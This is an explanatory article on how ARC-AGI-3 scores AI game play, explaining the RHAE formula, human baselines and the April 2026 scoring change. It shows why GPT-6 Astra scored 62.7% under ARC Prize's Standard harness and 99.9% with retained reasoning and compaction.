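# High benchmark scores as evidence of AGI, and how test setup changes them

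## What do "AGI", "benchmark" and "harness" mean?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the artificial intelligence model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system works out unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% on it under one setup and 99.9% under another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that designed the test. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

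The same model got both scores, but the software that connected it to the games was different. The disagreement about AGI is partly about what the word means.

### Benchmarks and models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the results. Researchers give the same tasks to several AI systems, and often to some people, to compare their scores. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on about forty benchmarks, from very hard mathematics to filling in forms on a computer.

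A benchmark becomes saturated when systems score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In that launch post, five models from two companies all score between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the ARC-AGI series. Those scores are too close to rank the models sensibly.

A percentage on a benchmark is not always the share of tasks solved. On ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how many actions the system needed compared with people playing the same game for the first time, so a system can finish every game and still score well below 100%.

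A model is a very large mathematical function, fitted to enormous amounts of text and other data, that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. ChatGPT is a product with a model inside it. Outsiders rarely get a copy of a commercial model, so they use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. ARC Prize tests commercial models this way.

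Models read and write in tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a single digit. Companies charge by the token, and OpenAI's standard price for Astra is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once. Astra's is about 1.05 million, according to the Israeli news site ynet, in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

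That is longer than most books, but games can fill it quickly. One ARC-AGI-3 screen is a grid of up to 4,096 cells. OpenAI's software for splitting text into tokens turns each character of such a grid into roughly one token, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, even a window of 1.05 million tokens holds at most about 250 full screens, and a long game can exceed that.

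Current models usually generate working text, made up of plans, guesses and checks, before their visible reply. This text is called private reasoning because the company does not share it in full. ARC Prize could not read Astra's, even while running the tests. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this text a model generates before it acts, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels, from "none" to "max".

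### What a harness does

A model turns one piece of text into another and then stops, so it needs another program to play a game. That program, the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), sends the model the current screen, carries out the move it outputs, and sends back the next screen.

ARC Prize's instructions for building your own games include a toy game that shows the loop. Coloured blocks appear on a grid, a click removes a block, and the level ends when no blocks remain. The player isn't told any of this. Suppose a model plays the game.

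The harness first sends a request. The request contains a short standing instruction, identical for every game, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It also contains the current screen, written out as rows of numbers in which each number stands for a colour. The model generates its private reasoning, perhaps to the effect that the patch of 9s near the middle might be an object and that clicking on it would be a cheap way to find out. Then comes the visible reply, which can be as short as this:

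`{"actions": [{"action_type": "ACTION6", "x": 32, "y": 32}]}`

In the format described in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, that means a click on the cell in column 32, row 32. If the reply is malformed, the harness requests another. If it is valid, the harness passes the click to the game's server. The server then returns a new screen, with the block gone, and a note that the game is not finished.

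The harness then has to put together a second request, and harnesses can differ a great deal in how they do this. The model retains nothing from the first request except what the second request contains or what the company's servers have stored and attach to it. Someone therefore has to decide how many of the old screens to include, if any, and whether to include the private reasoning or only the visible reply. These choices matter little in the toy game, where a model with no record of earlier moves could still look at the remaining blocks and click again, but they matter a lot in a game where a player learns what a lever does on the first level and needs that knowledge two hundred moves later.

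ARC Prize reports results under two harnesses. Its Standard harness is minimal and the same for every provider. It passes the model's visible reply to the next turn, including any notes the model wrote in it, but drops the private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's general context-management features. For Astra, these are retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning available between requests, and compaction, which summarises older conversation instead of deleting it when the conversation grows too long. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter harness.

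A custom harness, in the strict sense, is one that somebody built or tuned for a particular benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction are not custom in this sense, because OpenAI uses them in its own products and offers them to developers for any task. Press reports sometimes blur this distinction. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, for example, calls the Provider Adapter run a "custom setup".

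### Two definitions of AGI

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, "as efficiently as a human can." The idea goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, which proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns new skills rather than by how well it performs any one task. On this view, a program that beats every human at Go after millions of practice games has shown great skill but rather little intelligence, because it needed so much experience to learn the game.

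OpenAI's Charter, which states the principles behind its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets no requirement for how quickly a system learns. A system could meet it after any amount of training, provided that it then did the work better than people and without someone directing each step.

ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire but requires only that a system match people, while the Charter's covers most paid work and requires that a system outperform them. A system trained on millions of examples from law, accounting and programming might outperform people at most jobs and still need a thousand times more practice than a child to learn a new card game. That system would meet only the Charter's definition, while one that learned everything exactly as fast and as well as an average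 person would meet only ARC Prize's.

Neither definition comes with an agreed measurement. ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it expects to need new ones as that gap changes. OpenAI's more recent *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing, according to the technology news site The New Stack, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on ARC Prize's definition, because it measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new. It bears less directly on the Charter's definition, because solving these games is not a job.

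### The ARC-AGI tests and the people behind them

Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 and founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop in April 2024. Greg Kamradt is its president. The foundation maintains the benchmarks, tests commercial models on them and runs a yearly competition for open-source solutions, with over $2 million in prizes in 2026. Donations fund the foundation, and some come from AI companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that donors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks and no influence over what it publishes or when, and three outside academics review the policy.

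The series has had three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy. Two testers who attempted the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but made the rules more intricate. A person spends about five minutes on average on a puzzle, compared with about thirty seconds for the older ones. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the static puzzles with interactive games that have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The leading commercial models all scored below 1% on it at its release.

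A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Human players get a coloured picture. Models get the same grid as whole numbers from 0 to 15, in the format that ARC Prize's *Game Schema* lays down. The controls are few:

- four actions that usually mean up, down, left and right;
- one action whose effect varies from game to game, such as rotating an object or picking it up;
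- a click on any chosen cell;
- undo, and a reset that restarts the level.

Most games use only some of these actions. The server lists which ones are available, but if clicking is among them, it doesn't show which cells respond, according to ARC Prize's guide to the controls. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The player has to work out the rest, including what counts as winning. Each game is a series of levels. The first serves as a tutorial without words, and is easy enough that pressing buttons at random sometimes completes it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game, tu93, is a sort of maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers avoided letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to rely only on ideas that nearly everyone grasps: objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall, and some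 objects act with a purpose. They considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level without having seen the game before.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Demonstrating the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the AI companies' servers during a test | Testing commercial models |
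| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a very few partners | The prize competition |

The middle set is "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies not to retain the data, but accepts that a little may leak over time.

The foundation's documents conflict on whether the public or private games are harder. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, for both people and AI. But ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set than on the public one. One comparison supports the paper. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI, and 7.8% on the semi-private games, according to the official leaderboard. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model,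 with scores at the low end of the scale. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both come from the semi-private set.

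## How does ARC-AGI-3 turn game play into a score?

ARC Prize scores every ARC-AGI-3 run by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which combines how far a system got in each game with how efficiently it played. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are both RHAE scores.

### The calculation

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the current rules. An action is any move, click or other input that affects the game. A click made to find out what a button does counts as much as a click made to win, but private reasoning doesn't count, even if a model generates a hundred pages of it before a click. RHAE therefore depends on how much a system interacts with a game, regardless of how much computing it uses.

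Each level has a human baseline, which is a number of actions based on tests with people. To score a level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10, an AI that finishes in 10 actions scores 1, one that takes 13 scores 0.59, and one that takes 20 scores 0.25. An AI that never finishes the level scores 0.

ARC Prize caps the level score at 1.15 so that one shortcut can't dominate a game's score. Sources differ on whether the cap applies before or after squaring. The formula in the foundation's paper limits the ratio and then squares it. That order made no difference at launch, when the limit was 1.0, but with a limit of 1.15 it would allow a level score of 1.3225. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a paper about a game-playing system that explores before it plans, gives the cap as 1.15 squared.

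In the current methodology, the squaring comes before the cap, because an AI that beats the human baseline "can receive at most 1.15" for the level. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on a system that writes programs to model each game, gives the same order in what it describes as the official scorecards' formula. An AI reaches the cap once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score for the level.

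The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. The formula in ARC Prize's paper is for a five-level game, but the public games have six to ten levels. In a ten-level game, the last level counts for about 18%.

The game score also can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. An AI that finishes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was. Without this limit, bonuses on early levels could partly make up for a level the AI never finished.

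The total is the plain average over all games. For commercial models that means the 55 semi-private games, and ARC Prize uses a single run without averaging over several. In symbols:

```
level score = min( (human baseline / AI actions)², 1.15 )
              or 0 if the AI did not finish the level

game score  = the smaller of
              sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers
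              sum of finished level numbers       / sum of all level numbers

total       = average of the game scores
```

### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI finishes the first four.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
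| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column adds up to 7 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 7/15, or 46.7%. That is below the 66.7% limit for four finished levels, so the limit has no effect. Of the 53.3 points the AI lost, 33.3 came from the unfinished level and 20 from using twice the baseline number of actions on levels 1 and 3.

If the AI had finished level 2 in 10 actions, the squared ratio would be 4. The cap would reduce that to 1.15, and the game score would rise to 48.7%. If the cap were applied to the ratio before squaring, the game score would be 51.0%.

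Suppose an AI finishes every level of every game but always needs twice the human number of actions. Every level score is 0.25, so the total is 25%. An AI that played a quarter of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the others would also score 25%, so the total alone doesn't show whether an AI finishes every game inefficiently or fails most of them.

Scores near the top of the scale are much less ambiguous. An average of 99.9% over 55 games means Astra lost only about five or six points in total. Failing just the last level of a ten-level game would have taken 18 points off that game's score, so Astra must have finished essentially everything in that run. Its 62.7% could reflect a mixture of unfinished games and slow ones.

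According to the foundation's paper, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This cutoff limits spending, since a full test could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. Any level it interrupts would have scored less than 4% (1/5 squared), so the direct loss is tiny. The indirect loss could be larger because levels open in order, so a model stopped on level 2 can't try level 3, where it might have used what it had learned. The paper acknowledges that the cutoff may lower scores somewhat. ARC Prize usually illustrates the squared penalty with a run that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and earns 1%, but the cutoff would have ended that run after 50 actions.

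### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize tested members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco. According to its post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which released the recordings for the public games, the participants varied in education, income, occupation and age. ARC Prize says that it did not select people for experience or skill at puzzles, and that the organisers did not mention AI testing to them.

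Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They played about nine games per session. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level at any time. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. Participants received the same short instruction and list of available controls as the models.

About ten people tried a typical game. Most of the public games had between 10 and 15 plays, but one, lp85, had 54.

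The foundation's paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which ended up in the benchmark. The dataset post gives 458 participants, and neither document explains the difference. The smaller figure can't be the number of people who played the public games, because those games had only 342 plays in total. It may exclude people who played only rejected games, or people whose sessions were thrown out because they skipped quickly from game to game. The difference is too small to affect how the scores should be read.

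To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the players by how few actions they used and takes the median. If the number of players is even, it takes whichever of the middle two used more actions, so with either four or five players, the one with the third-fewest actions sets the baseline. ARC Prize calls this person the "upper median human". The ranking includes only people who completed the level, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness that shows models the games as pictures, also notes. ARC Prize repeats the ranking for each level, so the baseline for a whole game may combine the results of several people.

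### The change of April 2026

At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-fastest player on each level, and the cap was 1.0. The designers chose that baseline to exclude the one outstanding performance while still setting a demanding standard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that they moved the baseline to the median and the cap to 1.15 on 14 April. The foundation added the limit based on finished levels to its software the same day (ARC Prize, 2026). The limit had been unnecessary when no level could score above 1.

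By then people had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games, and ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, with a baseline near the best human result, a single unlucky guess could dominate a player's score. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and those who guessed wrong could no longer achieve the lowest action count. Second, a player could beat the baseline comfortably on every level except one and still finish below 100%.

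In the five-level game, suppose an AI beats the baseline by a wide margin on levels 1 to 4, then takes 60 actions on level 5, where the baseline is 50. The game scores 89.8% under the old cap and 99.8% under the new one. If the AI had taken 59 actions on level 5, it would have scored 100% under the new cap. Under ARC Prize's own formula, an AI can score 100% on a game even if it takes somewhat more actions than the median player on one level, as long as it takes fewer on others. So ARC Prize's post isn't quite right to describe a 100% score as meaning that the AI matched or beat the median player's efficiency on every level. An AI can't carry a surplus from one game to another, because each game's score is capped at 100%.

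According to ARC Prize, the new baseline changed overall scores by about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. It made no difference on levels that only two or three people had finished, because the second-fastest of two or three players is also the upper median. On other levels, the baseline became easier to match. ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions on the day it changed the baseline, which makes the effect of the scoring rule harder to isolate.

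The foundation's paper exists in two versions with different launch scores. The new baseline may explain the difference, but this hasn't been established. The scores published at launch were 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok 4.20. If every baseline had risen by a tenth, Gemini's 0.37% would have become about 0.45%. Individual baselines could have moved by much more, especially on short early levels, so a shift of a few tenths of a point is conceivable. But the April post doesn't mention rescoring the launch runs, and a model gets no credit for a level it didn't finish, whatever the baseline. A new test run or the new game versions could equally have changed the scores.

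### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's core claim is that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people finished each game on their first try. The claim is true partly because the designers revised or dropped games that failed this test.

Two out of ten is also a fairly low bar. If only one person in five can finish a game, there is still about a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it.

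People finished the whole game in 145 of the 342 plays listed in the dataset for the public games, or 42%, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. ARC Prize says that five or more people typically solved each game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games.

An RHAE of 100% is roughly what someone would get by finishing every game at the pace of the median successful player, not the average person's score. OpenAI estimated from the recordings that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The company had an interest in the result, since it published the estimate in a post arguing that the official harness had held back OpenAI's model.

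The estimate does look plausible, though. ARC Prize lists how many levels each person completed in the five public games that had exactly ten plays. If all of those people had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been about 67%, and the limit on game scores means that playing faster could not have raised it. Some of them must have been slower than the baseline, because about half of the people who complete a level are slower than the median, and squaring increases the penalty for being slower. These five games were also easier than average, since people finished the game in 56% of plays, compared with 42% overall. An average of around 48% for the whole public set would not be surprising.

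GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% on the public games under the official harness looks higher when compared with the average tester's score instead of 100%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, it is more than a quarter of what the average tester scored.

### Is the comparison fair?

Critics of the scoring rule argue that it favors people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale." People got credit as a group for solving every game, while each model got a score for its efficiency relative to the second-fastest human player. An announcement that humans score 100% and AI scores below 1% therefore compares two different quantities.

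Switching to the median fixed part of this problem, but each level's baseline still leaves out everyone who failed that level. This matters most on late levels, where the fewest people remain and the weights are greatest. On the final level of bp35, for example, the baseline in the dataset comes from only two of the fourteen people who started the game. A model that gets stuck there scores zero for the level, while the twelve people who didn't finish it don't affect the baseline.

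Squaring also makes small differences look large. Someone who finished every game but needed 50% more actions than the baseline would score 44%, though most people would call that a decent first attempt.

Another complaint is that the models aren't instructed to limit their actions. OpenAI notes that the models don't know how they will be scored and can't see their score as they play. This objection seems weaker, because the human testers were in much the same position. They earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing extra for finishing it in fewer moves. If anything, the limited session gave them a reason to hurry, which may have made them click more freely.

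The designers defend the individual rules in their paper:

- They count actions from first contact with the game because the total then includes both the cost of working out the rules and the cost of acting on them.
- They square the ratio because a system that stumbles on the answer by trying everything would otherwise earn too much. Without squaring, twice the human number of actions would earn half marks.
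- They compare level by level because levels differ greatly in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5, so a single total for the game would hide how a player did on the short levels.
- They give later levels more weight because chance can sometimes solve an early one, while a late one usually requires an understanding of the game.

These are good reasons if the aim is to measure efficient learning. A test that gave full marks for finishing would reward a program that pressed buttons at random for long enough without learning anything. The designers can also reply that the completion figures understate what people can do. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, far short of the 20-minute prompt, so many people seem to have given up and moved on. That was often a sensible choice, because testers were paid $5 for each game they finished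 and had a fixed session. A tester who had to stay with one game might well have finished it.

RHAE does not rank a model against the population. A score of 50% doesn't mean that a model has beaten half of humanity, and a model with 30% may have done better than many of the participants. The test is harder than the phrase "easy for humans" suggests, which makes a score near 100% more impressive. A system with that score has done about as well as the median successful player on nearly every level, which is well beyond the average tester. Astra did better still in one of its Provider Adapter runs, using fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize.

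OpenAI's 48% still isn't comparable with Astra's scores, because it comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The foundation has released human recordings only for the public games, so outsiders can't work out how the average tester did on the games that Astra played.

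## Why did the same model score 62.7% and 99.9%?

Both scores come from the same 55 semi-private games and the same scoring rules. The harnesses differed in how much of a game's history Astra could use when choosing its next move, because only the Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's private reasoning and summarised older conversation.

Astra's headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, 62.7% at "max" and 99.9% at "high". At "max", it scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so changing only the harness added 35.9 points. At "high", the same change added 45.1 points.

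### One game under two harnesses

The public game cd82 has six levels. In each one, the player has to copy a pattern in the top left corner using two actions, one that rotates a container of paint and one that pours the paint. The player finishes the level by turning the container the right way and then pouring. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's review of recorded runs, describes these rules.

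Suppose that after six moves, a model has seen the container rotate and the paint pour. In its private reasoning, it has concluded that the container's direction determines where the paint lands, and it has planned to test this against the pattern in the corner. Its visible replies contain only the moves and a few notes, such as "this action rotates the object".

When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, it found that the official harness of July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On move seven, for example, the model would receive the earlier screens, its moves and its brief notes, but not its plan or its conclusion about the direction. It would have to work both out again on every move, and might reach a different conclusion each time.

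After a few dozen moves, rolling truncation would start to remove the screens too. The July harness kept only the latest 175,000 characters of conversation and deleted older messages. One full screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 fit. By move 200, the model could see nothing from before roughly move 158. If it had finished the first level, a tutorial, on move 30, it would have lost every screen from that level.

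A model could preserve what it had learned by writing it in its visible replies and copying those notes into later replies before the harness deleted the earlier ones. To do that well, it would have to predict early in a game which details would matter later.

Retained reasoning removes much of this burden. Each reply from OpenAI's API has an ID. If the next request includes that ID, OpenAI's system keeps the earlier private reasoning in the conversation. On move seven of cd82, the model would still have its conclusion and plan, and could go straight to the test.

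All that reasoning fills the context window sooner. OpenAI's software deals with this through compaction. Once the conversation reaches a set length, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and the game continues. A useful summary of cd82 might replace dozens of screens with a few sentences on what each action does, what the pattern in the corner is for, and which ideas have already failed. A summary can omit something important or preserve a mistake, but it can also keep early discoveries available to the model.

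| Move | What the model has under July's official harness | What it has with retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Six earlier moves, with their screens and brief notes | The same, plus the private reasoning behind each move |
| 60 | About the last 42 screens, with their moves and notes | A summary of the early moves, then the later ones with their reasoning |
| 200 | About the last 42 screens, and nothing from the first level | A summary that can include the rules from the first level, then the latest moves with their reasoning |

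OpenAI gives another reason to prefer compaction. A nearly full context window can slightly impair a model's performance, and rolling truncation keeps the window nearly full for most of a long game.

Instead of deleting or summarizing what the model has seen and done, a system can record all of it and let the model search the record with code. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a system that does this, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

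ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter harness as preserving reasoning "between requests", and a request normally produces one move. This does not give a model a memory of earlier attempts at the test, and nothing in ARC Prize's descriptions suggests that Astra played a game and then used its memories of it in a second scored run. If a model restarts a level within a run, it presumably keeps its reasoning from before the restart, as a human player would.

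### Did earlier models forget, or fail to understand?

Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize had explained low scores differently. It reviewed 160 recorded runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another action pour paint. It never combined these observations into a plan, and it scored 0% on the game. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

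ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 produced many theories without settling on one. On another game, ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect central to the puzzle, but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5 behaved roughly as one would expect of a model that loses its reasoning after every move and has to interpret the game afresh. This explanation is somewhat tentative, because ARC Prize studied the model in a special analysis mode that asked for fuller explanations and took its official score from a separate run.

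Memory loss explains Opus 4.7's mistakes less well. That model kept using the same false theories for long stretches, so some information was evidently carrying over from move to move. Its failure in cd82 also began within six moves, before rolling truncation could have deleted anything. Determining how much of the problem came from the harness requires running one model under both conditions, because the replays alone can't show it.

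### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% under the official harness, and generated about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

When OpenAI retained the reasoning, it noticed that Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies over a whole game. When OpenAI then replaced rolling truncation with compaction, the score rose further and Sol used fewer output tokens. OpenAI published only the combined result, so the experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

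The drop in token use supports OpenAI's account of what went wrong. A model that reconstructs the rules before every move generates much the same reasoning hundreds of times. If forgetting had been a minor problem, keeping the old reasoning would not have cut the output so sharply.

Training may also have contributed to the gap. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that removes that reasoning both takes away information and puts the model in a situation unlike its training. Sol might have scored better without its earlier reasoning if OpenAI had trained it to keep good notes.

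OpenAI, which was testing its own model, also rebuilt the harness on a newer API and set the length limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says the new limit matters little because the text is almost entirely grids. The comparison still changed more than the two settings, but the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a large effect in the same direction.

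The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol under the official harness. This comparison isn't valid because the 38.3% comes from the public games, while the other two scores come from the semi-private ones. Sol's improvement should be measured from 13.3%, which makes it a bit less than threefold, not almost fivefold as it would look from 7.8%.

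Opus 5 might even outscore Sol on the same games. If retained reasoning and compaction had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, Sol would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5. This is only a guess, because the factor could differ between the two sets of games. Reasoning effort also differed. OpenAI ran Sol at "max", but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score only for "high", because the testing window was short.

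### Was Astra's Standard harness the same as July's?

ARC Prize's documentation doesn't make clear whether the Standard harness keeps a model's notes for the whole game. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the harness as carrying the model's chosen notes "throughout the environment", meaning the whole game. But under July's rolling truncation, old notes disappeared along with the messages that contained them. Either ARC Prize changed this by September, or the phrase describes what a careful model can achieve by recopying its notes.

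ARC Prize's developer guide, *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, doesn't give a limit on conversation length and refers readers to the code repository for implementation details. The 16 KB limit it mentions applies to the record of each action that the harness sends to ARC Prize, not to what the model can see.

If the September harness preserved notes better than July's, an unknown share of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from the harness.

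### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under each harness. All twelve scores come from the semi-private games, and the dollar figures are the cost of the whole run at retail prices.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
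| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Scores varied by 45 points across reasoning-effort settings under the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points under the Provider Adapter harness. This would make sense if much of the extra reasoning under the Standard harness went into rebuilding what the model had already worked out. A model that still has access to its earlier work gains less from thinking longer before each move. The 100% maximum also hides differences, because a system that already scores 98% can gain at most 2 points.

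With reasoning effort at "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at "max" under the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated this result as the most telling in the table. It is also the hardest to explain. If "none" means that Astra generated no private reasoning, there was none for the harness to retain. The 61.5-point difference between the harnesses at that level would then have to come from compaction, or from some other difference in how much of the visible conversation each harness keeps.

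Astra could still have reasoned in its visible replies, so "none" doesn't show that it played without reasoning. Runs with only one of the two features switched on would show what each contributes, but ARC Prize hasn't published any.

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at the "none" setting and 17.5% at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Chance is a possible cause, since each score comes from a single run. But even if luck alone decided whether each game scored 0% or 100%, the difference between two runs of 55 games would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and a gap of at least 17.7 points would occur only about one time in thirty. Real runs should vary less than that, because some games are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard. Chance is therefore a rather weak explanation, though an odd result is more likely to appear somewhere in a table of twelve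 than in a single comparison.

Alternatively, a little private reasoning may have lowered the score. At "none", any working has to appear in the visible reply, which the Standard harness passes on to later moves. At "low", some of that working may have moved into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. Astra would then have reasoned slightly more on each move but had fewer notes from earlier ones. At higher levels, it may have reasoned well enough on each move to make up for the missing notes. Anyone with the replays could check this by comparing the length and content of Astra's visible notes at "none" and "low".

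The gap between 99.9% at "high" and 98.6% at "max" is too small to mean much. One complete game out of 55 is worth more than 1.3 points, so a single bad game could account for nearly all of the difference. The gap doesn't show that "high" is the better setting, or that too much reasoning hurts Astra when its memory is intact. ARC Prize's figures for Astra's action efficiency come from the "max" run, so they don't describe the run that scored 99.9%.

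The Provider Adapter run cost 34% to 60% less than the Standard run at every level of reasoning effort. The six Provider Adapter runs cost about $118,000 in total, roughly half the $240,000 for the Standard runs. Higher reasoning effort also tended to make a run cheaper, which is surprising if reasoning is the main expense.

This is probably because every request also includes the earlier conversation, and OpenAI charges for those tokens as input. At Astra's standard price, 100,000 tokens of history cost a dollar before the model generates anything. A model that thinks longer but needs half as many moves can easily cost less. The "low" run under the Standard harness is an exception, because it scored poorly but cost less than both "medium" and "none". If ARC Prize applied its cutoff on actions, that run may have been cheaper because Astra got stuck on early levels in more games and so made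 fewer moves.

The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. The foundation doesn't explain the exception in its post on Astra.

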